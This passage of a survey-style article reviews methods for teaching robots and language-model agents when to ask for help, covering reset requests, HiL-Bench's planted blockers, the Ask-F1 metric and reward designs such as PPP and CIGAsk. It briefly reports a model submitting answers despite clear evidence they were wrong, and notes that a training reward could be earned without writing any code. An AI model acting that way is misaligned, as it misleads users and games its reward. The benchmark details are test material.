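| Crossing a maze | Falling into a trench | Every 500 steps | 3,260 |
| Placing a mug on a table | Dropping it outside a boundary | 80 | 1,021 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Running at a set speed | Flipping onto its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

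In the mug and peg tasks, the agent asked for roughly one reset every 25,000 steps, and it asked less often as training went on. Xie and colleagues report up to 15 times fewer interventions than earlier methods. One of these, Leave No Trace, trains a second policy to return to the start and asks for a reset when that fails. Another method, MEDAL, has no rule for requesting early resets. It used only ten resets but made little progress on the task, so a low number of interventions doesn't by itself show that a method works.

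In the running task, PAINT needed about as many resets as a version of an earlier safety method that received a label at each of 3 million steps. In the maze, two such methods used 200,000 labels. PAINT therefore saves even more on labels than on resets, but labels are still most of the person's work, with about 13 per reset in the mug task and 17 in the peg task.

Xie and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an imperfect classifier can cost. If its estimate is never off by more than δ in any state, the agent loses at most

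2δ(R_max − R_min + ε) / (1 − γ)²

in return, where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step and ε is the extra penalty for irreversible states. The limit is too loose to be of practical use. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and an error of 1%, it allows a loss of more than 200, although the highest possible return is 100.

The classifier's mistakes depend on what the agent has practiced. In the maze, it correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible but marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. This helped by keeping the agent on the path, but if the goal moved, the same classifier would presumably make the agent ask for help in safe places. Conversely, an agent that first gets stuck late in training may not recognize the problem and could then go a long time without asking for help. Xie and colleagues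 acknowledge this, the need for thousands of labels, and the lack of tests on real robots.

### Return variance on robot arms

Two of HULA's designers later worked on robot arms that learn from recorded demonstrations. In *Uncertainty Comes for Free* (He, Cao and Ciocarlie, 2025), the robot still trains without a helper but uses a different signal to decide when to ask. Its policy is a diffusion model, which starts from a random movement and corrects it in stages until it resembles the demonstrations. The program samples positions around the robot's gripper and checks which way the policy would correct each one. If the corrections scatter widely or form groups that point in different directions, the robot asks a person to take control for a few steps.

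One set of demonstrations showed a robot opening each of three drawers equally often, with no indication of which one the person wanted. The trained robot asked for help when it had to choose a drawer. Once the person had steered it toward one, it finished alone. The comparison below gives the average number of steps a person had to control for the robot to succeed every time:

| Method | Lifting unfamiliar objects | Stacking cups | Opening a drawer |
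|---|---|---|---|
| HULA, adapted to recorded data | 55.7 | 54.0 | 21.7 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 33.5 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
| Diff-DAgger | 30.2 | 32.0 | 16.0 |
| Diffusion uncertainty | 16.9 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Length of a whole attempt | 76.6 | 147.8 | 114.8 |

ThriftyDAgger asks for help when a state looks unfamiliar or risky, and Diff-DAgger asks when the diffusion model fits the planned action poorly. He and colleagues think HULA did worst because it could not use a sparse reward in recorded data. Demonstrations usually succeed, so their returns vary little and give HULA little to learn from. The original HULA was trained by trial and error on data that included its own failures, so this result is mainly evidence against using return variance with demonstrations. The drawer task is also hard for any reward-based signal if opening any drawer counts as success in training.

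On four tasks with a real robot arm, a person controlled an average of 6.5 to 8.4 steps per attempt, out of 49 to 112. The help given when the robot asked was also good training data. On the real lifting task, training on 80 steps of help raised unaided success on unfamiliar objects from 16% to 63%, while training on 132 steps of ordinary demonstrations raised it to 31%.

Danesh and colleagues tested training without a helper more broadly, on 19 sets of tasks in mazes, video games and simulated robotics. To choose an asking threshold without an expert, they used the trained agent as the expert and a deliberately weakened copy as the novice. This worked fairly well, and choosing perfectly among the candidate policies made little difference in most cases. However, in 10 of the 19 sets, a policy trained with the real expert did substantially better. That policy had also trained on the test tasks,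 so the gap shows the combined benefit of knowing the expert and the tasks.

No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 sets, and asking at random at a well-chosen rate often beat more elaborate methods. Policies trained with the expert usually did better when they could see the surroundings directly, not just the novice's internal signals. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to work alone learns little usable information about its own uncertainty. This criticism applies only partly to HULA, which is explicitly trained to estimate uncertainty.

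### Replacing the helper with a program

The 70,000 calls matter much less if a program can answer them. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot that can ask questions as one of its actions. If a person asks for "the cup" in a home with several, the robot can ask yes-or-no questions about the cup's appearance, location or size. A language model with access to the simulator's data supplies the answers. Because there are only three types of question, the researchers could work out the answers in advance, which made large-scale training practical.

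The robot's success rate was 40.3% higher than the other methods' in unfamiliar homes, and 19.1% higher on tasks that needed more questions than the training tasks did. But when the reward covered physical progress but not the choice of questions, the robot did little better than chance. Having a helper in training is not always enough for an agent to learn what help is useful for.

*Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) combines the two approaches. A navigation policy first trains alone and then stays fixed while a separate policy learns when to hand control to a person. A route planner stands in for the person, and the penalty for using it grows with the share of actions the planner has already taken. The longer first stage therefore needs no helper, but the navigator itself cannot learn to head for places where help would be useful, which the penalty-based agent learned to do in the shortcut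 world.

Help given during use can also become training data. At the end of each simulated day, some versions of *PACT*, the household assistant that works with people over many days, retrain the parts that decide whether to ask. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot's alert policy on records of past interventions.

In other cases the helper is available only during training. In *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) let an expert and a learner take turns in blocks of several steps. The expert's share of the blocks grows when its blocks earn more reward than the learner's and shrinks when they earn less. Without a penalty, this share stops changing once the two are equally good, so the learner may never have to work alone. A small penalty on the expert's blocks fixes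 this. Across 34 tasks, the expert's share fell to zero as the learner improved, and it fell faster for weaker experts. Penalizing help can therefore teach an agent to work without it entirely, which is useful when the helper won't be available later.

### Resets on real robots

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that when a robot practicing without supervision drops an object or leaves its workspace, learning stops. It recommends that evaluations record human resets and interventions. Two robots with the same number of attempts may have needed very different amounts of help.

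PAINT checks only whether the robot can get back to its starting point, but a robot can also waste time in states that it could easily leave. *UniIntervene* (2026) tracks whether the current attempt is still gaining value and treats a stall as the signal to intervene. *ARMADA* (2025) lets robots detect their own failures and rewind before a person takes over, because a mug that has fallen on its side may be hard even for the person to pick up. Over three rounds of training, ARMADA's success rate rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times the gain of a method that needs someone watching full-time. The gains were noticeably smaller without rewinding.

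Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, propose penalizing each request for help, along with the robot's time and wear. So far they have tested only two simpler rules on hardware, using a low-cost arm that moves a cube into a tray and back. One rule calls a person only if the cube is out of reach, and the other also calls after two failures in a row. Over 51 minutes, the arm succeeded on 79% of attempts under the first rule and 66% under the second. It asked for help twice as often per success under the second rule. Most of the extra human time went on cubes the arm had knocked out of reach. Five sessions are too few to say which rule is better.

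Counting failures was of little use, probably because the arm was about as likely to succeed after a failure as at any other time. In the logs, it succeeded on 8 of the 13 tries that followed a failure to place the cube, close to its overall rate of 28 successes in 47 attempts.

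## Building training tasks in which asking is the right choice

Even with a helper available throughout training, an agent learns to ask for help only if asking increases its reward on the tasks it practices. On most standard coding and database tasks, asking never does, because the instructions are complete and a person's answer adds nothing. Any penalty for asking then lowers the agent's reward.

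Deleting a detail from the instructions may not make asking the right choice if the reward depends only on the final result. Suppose the agent must write a program that retries a failed download, and the instructions no longer give the number of retries. If the right number is 3 in nine cases out of ten, an agent that always writes 3 earns 0.90 on average, while an agent that asks earns 0.85 after a penalty of 0.15. Guessing is the better policy here, but the agent may also start guessing details that have no usual value. A lucky guess also scores the same as a checked answer, so the reward gives the agent no reason to check.

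*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of several widely used test sets. The data company Scale AI released the paper's own test set, HiL-Bench, in April 2026. An agent can almost never complete its tasks by guessing.

### How annotators build a task

Half of the 300 tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent must fix a problem in a real codebase. The other half come from BIRD, where it must turn a question in ordinary language into a database query. Trinh and colleagues picked tasks that leading models solve about 85% of the time when given all the information and three tries. They avoided an older coding set, SWE-Bench Verified, because models had memorized many of its problems, and an agent that remembers a solution doesn't need to ask.

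Annotators then plant three to five blockers in each task, 1,131 in total. They may edit the request, the code, the database and its documentation, but they may not leave visible gaps such as "TODO". About 42% of the blockers are missing information, such as how short a stop must be to count as quick in a question about the number of "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", a list that varies from one user to another. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in southern California.

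Each blocker must meet seven criteria, and reviewers reject it if it fails any of them:

| Criterion | Requirement | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The gap could arise in real work | A standard function with an arbitrary new name |
| Criticality | Without the answer, the result is wrong or unusable | A detail that someone could polish afterward |
| Objectivity | There is one exact answer | "Use an appropriate separator" |
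| Vast search space | The agent can't find the answer by guessing or searching | Common defaults, such as 3 retries |
| Independence | The answer doesn't give away another blocker | Two gaps that one answer fills |
| No contamination | The answer appears nowhere in the agent's material | A value that the test files reveal |
| Not contrived | The gap grows out of the existing task | A requirement no reasonable engineer would think of |

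Two automated tests check the finished task. When the reference models have no way to ask, they must pass no more than 5% of the time. When they are given all the answers, at least one must pass close to 90% of the time. So p is at most 0.05 and h is about 0.9. A task with four blockers needs four questions, and asking all four is worthwhile as long as the penalty for each is less than about 0.21. Asking only three is worthless, because the agent takes the penalties and still fails.

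A contradiction between two statements often leaves only two options, so an agent that guesses will be right half the time. In a task with four such blockers, it would guess all of them correctly about 6% of the time (1 in 16), which is still above the 5% limit. Most tasks therefore need at least one blocker with many possible answers.

The test with the answers supplied matters just as much, because clarification doesn't help an agent that can't do the task anyway. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to ask about vague database requests and tested it on six sets of them. In one set, the queries were so complex that the separate model responsible for writing them usually failed. Training raised the share of gaps in the requests that the questions covered from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the success rate stayed at 9.7%.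 An agent trained on such tasks for success alone would gain little by asking.

### A helper that answers only precise questions

The helper in HiL-Bench is a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a list of the task's blockers, their answers and sample questions for each. If the agent's question targets a blocker, the helper returns the stored answer. If the question is irrelevant or too broad, it replies "irrelevant question". A question that covers two blockers gets an answer to only one. These rules make the scoring repeatable, but a human colleague would probably answer both parts, or ask what the agent meant.

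The helper recognized 91% of the questions that human judges considered relevant. At that rate, it would reject at least one good question in about a third of tasks with four blockers, and the agent would get an answer only if it tried rephrasing. Trinh and colleagues reduced this problem by adding sample questions to tasks where the helper missed too many relevant ones.

Many of the gaps in HiL-Bench's tasks are invisible until the agent starts working. For example, the phrase "overall rating" looks clear until the agent opens the database and finds seven similar rating columns. The agent therefore has to notice during the work that it can't settle something, ask, and carry on. If every gap were visible in the request, an agent could learn to ask all its questions at the start and none later.

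To check that this works as intended, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests and the helper but no tools for looking at the database. The share of blockers the model asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the conflicting statements are often both in the request. Part of the overall drop may be due to the helper's strictness, since an agent that hasn't seen the seven columns can hardly ask a precise question about them.

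### Scoring the questions

A pass rate alone would favor an agent that asks about everything. HiL-Bench therefore also reports Ask-F1, which combines two measures:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This kind of average, the harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them with 50 questions, of which only four are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so

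Ask-F1 = 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 14.5%.

An ordinary average would give 44%. The agent would have scored 61.5% if it had resolved the same four blockers with eight questions, and 88.9% with four.

If each relevant question resolves one new blocker, the formula reduces to 2a/(n + k), where a is the number of blockers resolved, n the number of questions and k the number of blockers. One more question then raises the expected score if its chance of resolving a new blocker is more than half the current score. An agent with a score of 80% should ask only if that chance is above 40%, while one with a score of 14.5% should ask if it is above about 7%. The threshold doesn't depend on how busy the helper is or how much harm a mistake would do, so Ask-F1 makes the same trade-off between needless questions and missed blockers in every task. A designer who knows how much of a burden questions place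 on the helper would want a different trade-off.

### How models did without special training

The paper's April 2026 results cover four models that had no training on these tasks. A model passes a task if at least one of its three tries succeeds.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
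| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
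| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The pass rates are so low partly because an agent fails the task if it misses a single blocker. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it finds all four in about 14% of its tries. With three tries per task, it finds all four at least once on about 36% of tasks, which is close to the 39% of database tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 passed. The same calculation predicts that GPT-5.4 would pass less than 1%, but it passed 17%, so it probably found every blocker on some tasks and few or none on the rest.

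The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.3 Codex asked roughly one question per database task, although the average task had four blockers. Gemini asked 6.6, many of them too broad. Claude sometimes submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong, even though the helper was available. It did this in 8 of 20 failures that the researchers classed as pursuing the wrong goal or making things up. All four models found fewer than 40% of the blockers in software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with a plausible one without noticing the gap.

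Newer models do much better. On December 5, 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59.0. The scores are unlabeled, but those for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex match the combined pass rates in the paper. Other old models score higher than in the paper (Claude Opus 4.6 has 38, up from 24), so the two sources are not directly comparable. Still, Muse Wonder passes about as many tasks with blockers as Claude Opus 4.6 passed in April with full information. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, which may have helped later models, and the ranking doesn't show how many needless questions the models asked.

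*HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up by Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), complicates their earlier claim that poor help-seeking is a flaw in the models themselves. They ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding agents, where the software around the model also affects what it does. They then added a separate tool for asking and strongly worded instructions, including a warning that the agent would fail if it did not ask. The pass rate of OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5, rose from 7% to 53%, and the number of questions it asked per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code's pass rate, with Claude Opus 4.7, rose only from 3% to 15%. For Codex, at least, much of the problem was a reluctance to ask that instructions could remove. But every HiL-Bench task has blockers, so telling the agent to ask was unlikely to hurt, and the gain doesn't show that Codex got better at judging when to ask.

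### Adding tasks that need no question

The same limitation applies to training. When every task has blockers, an agent can learn which questions to ask, but it can't learn that some tasks need none. This is like making every task hard in the earlier example of easy and hard tasks, so that always asking is the best policy. Ask-F1 can't score a task without blockers, because recall would be zero divided by zero. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-Bench* that reinforcement learning on the benchmark's tasks raised Ask-F1 by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, but the test tasks also all had blockers.

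One possible reply, from *HiL-Dynamics*, is that almost all real engineering problems are underspecified. That may be true, but many of the gaps in a real request have a sensible default or an answer somewhere in the code. An agent should fill these gaps without asking, and HiL-Bench excludes them by design.

The simplest remedy is to add complete tasks and count the questions agents ask on them. *CONTRA* (2026) tests coding agents on ClarifyCodeBench, which has 419 incomplete tasks and 80 complete ones, and reports the share of complete tasks on which an agent asks anything. Ghoroghchian and colleagues extend an Ask-F1-style reward to complete requests by giving 1 if the agent asks nothing and 0 if it asks. Trinh and colleagues already have a complete version of every HiL-Bench task, so they could run the same check.

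*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) builds a test set entirely from such pairs. In one complete task, the agent must predict the number of bicycle rentals from a column called "count". In the ambiguous version, the instruction is to "predict value", and the table has two columns, "val_1" and "val_2". One is the original and the other is a decoy. Both have the same distribution of values and the agent can predict them about equally well, so it can't tell from the data which one is meant. When five models had no way to ask, they predicted the wrong column in 39–63% of the ambiguous tasks and did not flag the problem.

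Stoisser and colleagues then let the models ask one question, under either a permissive or a conservative prompt. Under the permissive prompt, the models asked many questions on complete tasks, and 88% of those Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in the column tasks were about style. Under the conservative prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the ambiguous column tasks and none of the complete ones. In the ambiguous versions of a second group of tasks, the missing information was how the predictions would be scored. Under the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on only 5% of these, and GPT-5.4 asked on none. No combination of model and prompt did well on both groups.

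For training, mixed sets are available in much larger numbers. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train on three sets of questions in which 16%, 22% and 79% are ambiguous. A typical ambiguous question asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards the model for asking about ambiguous questions and penalizes it for asking about clear ones. On PACIFIC, the set with 16% ambiguous questions, the results were:

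| Method (7-billion-parameter model unless stated) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to ask first, then answer | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuning on example dialogues | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk, 3 billion parameters | 53.9% | 17.9% |
| CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% |

When it could choose whether to ask for clarification, the untrained model asked more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones. CIGAsk does far better, but it still asks about 26% of clear questions, and most questions in that mix are clear. Out of 1,000 questions, 160 are ambiguous, and the model asks about 140 of them. It also asks about 218 of the 840 clear ones, so 61% of its requests for clarification are needless. At the same two rates, only 7% would be needless if 79% of the questions were ambiguous. A report on needless requests should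 therefore give both rates and the mix, since a user's experience depends on all three.

Needless questions were also common in the database work of Ghoroghchian and colleagues. Training raised average recall across their six sets from 68.4% to 77.4%. Average precision rose only from 28.2% to 31.8%, so about two-thirds of the trained model's questions still revealed no new gap.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model's errors are needless questions or failures to ask, which can have very different consequences. For example, *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests on IN3, a mix of vague and complete instructions, and reports that its trained model correctly judges whether an instruction needs clarification 84% of the time, compared with 66% for the untrained model.

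A small training set may be enough to teach a model to decide whether to ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trains a model on dialogues where it must work out what a speaker is referring to. After only 150 examples, the model scored 0.978 out of 1 on deciding whether to ask. But when a dialogue needed two or more questions, it reached the right answer only 35% of the time. This rose to 71% with 11,035 examples and to 87% with 29,635, many of them synthetic. Most HiL-Bench tasks also need several questions, and their gaps are harder to spot, so 150 examples would probably be less effective there.

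### When nobody is there to ask

The helper in HiL-Bench is always available, so an agent that trains only with such a helper never has to choose a sensible action when it is unsure and no one can answer. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) presents a series of small tasks that include this situation.

In the simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten are the labels 0 to 9, which earn 1 if right and nothing if wrong. The eleventh is asking for help, which always earns 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing, for which no label is right. An ordinary agent, which picks the action with the highest predicted reward, asked for help on fewer than 2% of them. It predicts a reward for each label, and it fails to ask if even one of those ten predictions is wrongly above 0.25.

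As an alternative, the researchers train 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards. The networks agree on the rewards for digits and for asking for help, but disagree on those for clothing. The method repeatedly draws 20 networks and updates the policy to do better under the one that predicts the lowest reward for it. This makes asking for help the safest choice whenever the networks disagree. When the method computed a separate policy for each picture, the agent asked for help on 89% of the clothing and about 2% of the digits. When one policy had to cover all the clothing, the agent asked for help on 29% of it.

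This caution depends on having enough training tasks. In a version with slightly noisy rewards, making the method more cautious did not make agents more likely to ask when their networks had trained on only 1% of the digits. The networks had too few examples to learn that asking for help gives a small but reliable reward. With 10% of the digits, making the method more cautious again made agents more likely to ask.

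In the version where help is available only some of the time, a signal in the input shows whether it is. The stakes also vary by label. If a is the label, a right answer earns a + 1 and a wrong one loses (a + 2)/9. A blind guess has a one-in-ten chance of being right, so on average it earns

0.1 × (a + 1) − 0.9 × (a + 2)/9 = −0.1,

whichever label the agent picks. The labels differ only in risk. A wrong 0 loses about 0.22, while a wrong 9 loses about 1.22. Asking earns 0.05 when help is available, which is better than any blind guess. When help is unavailable, asking loses 1.22, as much as the worst mistake.

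On the clothing pictures, the cautious agents asked for help much more often than the ordinary ones when it was available. When it was unavailable, they never asked and chose lower-numbered labels, for which mistakes were less serious. They had learned this fallback without anyone telling them which actions were safe. The availability signal made this easier than it would be in most real work, where an agent may have to ask and wait before it finds out that nobody is there.

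## Rewarding language-model agents for useful questions

Once the training tasks contain blockers, asking can raise an agent's reward, but the agent still has to learn which of its questions did so. A reward at the end of the task is a single number for everything the agent did, which may include ten questions and fifty other actions. Researchers call dividing the credit among these actions "credit assignment". *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, points out that one wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

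Much of the work on training agents to ask questions uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes everything the model wrote in an above-average attempt more likely, and everything in a below-average attempt less likely.

Suppose a task has four blockers. One attempt resolves three of them with three precise questions, misses the fourth and fails. Another asks nothing and fails. Both get a reward of 0, so the first gets no credit for its good questions. If a third attempt succeeds after four useful questions and six useless ones, GRPO makes all ten more likely. An agent also gets a reward of 0 if it obtains all the information it needs but then makes a mistake in the work itself, which *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an "honorable failure".

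If every attempt in a group fails, each attempt's reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from them. This would happen often on HiL-Bench. Before Trinh and colleagues trained it on the benchmark, Qwen3 32B solved 11% of the test database tasks within three tries, or roughly 4% per try. In groups of eight attempts, all eight would fail on at least 73% of tasks like these. The model solved only 1% of software tasks within three tries, so all eight would fail on about 97% of those. Researchers therefore add a separate reward for the questions.

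### Points for hitting a blocker

HiL-Bench has a list of the blockers in each task, so a program can check every question against it. In the training run, a question earns 0.3 if it targets a blocker and loses 0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats one that the agent has already resolved. At the end, the agent also earns the share of the blockers it found:

R = 0.3 × hits − 0.1 × misses + (blockers found ÷ blockers in the task).

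Trinh and colleagues use this formula instead of Ask-F1, their combined score for relevant questions and resolved blockers. Ask-F1 is available only at the end, so using it would bring back the credit-assignment problem.

If q is the chance that a question hits a new blocker, the question itself earns on average

0.3q − 0.1(1 − q) = 0.4q − 0.1,

which is positive when q is above 25%. The final reward lowers this threshold. With four blockers, each new one adds another 0.25, so a hit is worth 0.55 and a question is worthwhile when q is above about 15%. With three blockers the threshold is 14%, and with five it is 17%.

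This reward penalizes useless questions less than Ask-F1 does. On a task with four blockers, an agent that finds them all with 12 questions earns 1.4, while one that asks only two questions, both good, earns 1.1. Ask-F1 reverses the ranking, scoring the first agent 50% and the second 67%. The training reward's ranking is arguably better, since an agent that finds only two of the four blockers will fail the task, but the first agent would make a person read eight useless questions.

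Trinh and colleagues add a rule that the final reward is 0 if the agent finds no blockers, to discourage it from never asking. The rule has no effect, because the share of blockers found is already 0 in that case. An agent that asks only useless questions earns less than the 0 it would get for staying silent, so a model whose early questions rarely find a blocker could learn to stop asking. The formula also doesn't reward solving the task, so an agent could ask four perfect questions, write no code and still earn the full 2.2.

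The researchers trained Qwen3 32B separately on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, then tested each version on 30 new tasks of each kind. Elfeki and colleagues, in Scale AI's copy of the same paper, give these Ask-F1 scores:

| Test tasks | Before training | Trained on the other kind of task | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% |

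When the model trained on the same kind of task, the share of tasks it solved within three tries rose from 11% to 24% for databases and from 1% to 7% for software. The trained model's Ask-F1 on database tasks was about level with Gemini 3.1 Pro's in the April results, but on software tasks it still scored below all four large models.

The gains in solved tasks are weak evidence by themselves. With 30 test tasks, a rise from 11% to 24% is about four more tasks solved, which could easily be chance, and a rise from 1% to 7% is about two. The Ask-F1 scores are based on more data, since the 30 tasks contain more than 100 blockers, and a rise from 18% to 46% is unlikely to be due to chance.

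Training on one kind of task improved the model on the other kind a little under half as much as training on that other kind directly. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of recognizing uncertainty it can't resolve by itself. The transfer seems real for database tasks, but the software scores are so low that the change may involve very few questions. For example, if half of the model's questions were relevant, an Ask-F1 of 4% would mean it found about 2 of some 107 blockers, and 12% would mean about 7.

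A simpler explanation also fits the results. The model may have learned to ask more often, and to ask one narrow question each time, without getting any better at noticing its own uncertainty. Those habits would help with both the database and the code tasks, which share a tool for asking, a style of blocker and a helper that accepts only narrow questions. Codex's improvement under stronger instructions showed that a greater willingness to ask can improve results considerably. A test on complete tasks, or with a different helper, would help distinguish the two explanations.

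### Penalties for the user's effort

HiL-Bench gives the same reward for every relevant question, whether a person could answer it from memory or would have to spend an hour reading code. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead bases the penalty for a question on how much work it makes for the user. Its method is called PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalization.

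They start with precise requests and have a language model make them vague. For software tasks, this cuts the average request from 194 words to 11. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, plays the user and can see the precise version. It answers the agent's questions and sorts them by effort:

| Effort | What the agent asks for | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Something in the precise request | +0.05 in total if all questions are of this kind |
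| Medium | Something the user doesn't know | −0.1 each |
| High | Something the user must investigate, such as by reading code | −0.5 each |

The agent's total reward is the sum of its task score, this effort reward, and a reward for respecting the user's stated preferences, such as being asked one question at a time. The task score ranges from 0 to 1, and a high-effort question is worthwhile only if it raises that score by more than 0.5. A medium-effort question is never worthwhile, because the user can only reply "I don't know". The agent can ask any number of low-effort questions without penalty, unless the user has a preference against them.

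The program also limits each attempt's total to between 0 and 1. If the agent scores 0 on the task, it gets the same total whether it asked one high-effort question or ten. The agent can therefore learn from the penalties only through attempts that at least partly succeed.

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, on web research and on software tasks where it must find the functions that need changing. The software results below come from 488 test tasks with vague requests:

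| Model | Task score | Low-effort sessions | Preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B, untrained | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Trained on task score only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Trained without the effort reward | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| PPP (all three rewards) | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 55.8 | 36.6% | 13.0% |

A session can count as high-effort even if the agent asked nothing, because a wrong answer to a vague request leaves the user to find and fix the mistake.

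PPP made the agent much easier to work with but no better at the task than training on the task score alone did, although it scored slightly higher on web research (26.6 against 25.5). An end-of-task reward seems to have worked well here because the software score gives partial credit for finding some of the right functions. Attempts at the same task therefore rarely all earn the same reward, and the model can learn from the differences. On HiL-Bench, by contrast, an attempt that misses a blocker fails.

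In preliminary runs without the effort bonus or penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and about half were good. With the penalties alone, it asked 0.81, and 90% were good. With both the penalties and the bonus, it asked 1.10, and 93% were good. The penalties cut the number of good questions from 2.39 per session to 0.72, and the bonus restored only some of them.

PPP also trained the agent on some precise requests, so it could learn that these need no questions. Before training, the agent asked at least one question on about half of the vague software requests. Afterward it did so on all of them, while still rarely asking on precise ones. The HiL-Bench experiment lacks this check on precise requests. The PPP agent was also tested on writing the whole fix, for which it had no training. On 100 vague requests, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and its questions rose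 from 0.1 to 1.8 per session. On precise requests, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%.

### Measuring what the answer adds

A low-effort question may still be useless. CIGAsk, which Li and colleagues trained on mixtures of clear and ambiguous questions, rewards a question according to how much its answer helps. A copy of the model, frozen before reinforcement learning starts, reads the conversation and assigns a probability to the known correct answer. It does this twice, once with the user's reply and once with the reply removed. The information gain is

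IG = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without it).

The earlier request for a company's operating loss carryforward could mean 2018 or 2019. Suppose the frozen copy gives the right figure, 73,260, a probability of 0.40. If the model asks "Which period are you asking about?" and the user replies that it is 2019, the probability might rise to 0.80, a gain of log(0.80/0.40), or about 0.69. When an untrained model asked "Could you provide more context?", the user only repeated the request, so the gain would be close to zero, and the model gave the wrong figure.

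Information gain applies only to questions that the model actually asks, so it can't show the model that it should have asked. CIGAsk therefore has an additional bonus, which depends on whether a person labeled the request as ambiguous:

| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If n is the chance that a request is ambiguous, asking earns 0.6n − 0.3 on average and not asking earns −0.3n. Ignoring any effect on the final answer, asking is better when n is above one third. Raising the bonus and penalties together from 0.3 to 0.5 would give the rule more weight relative to the answer score but wouldn't move the threshold. Not asking about a clear request earns zero. If it earned +0.3, the threshold would rise to one half and the model would be less ready to ask. A model that couldn't tell clear requests from ambiguous ones would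 learn never to ask on PACIFIC, where 16% are ambiguous, and always to ask on AmbigNQ, where 79% are.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the user, and removed each part of the reward in turn. These are the results on PACIFIC, where the answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer:

| Reward in addition to the answer score | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
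|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

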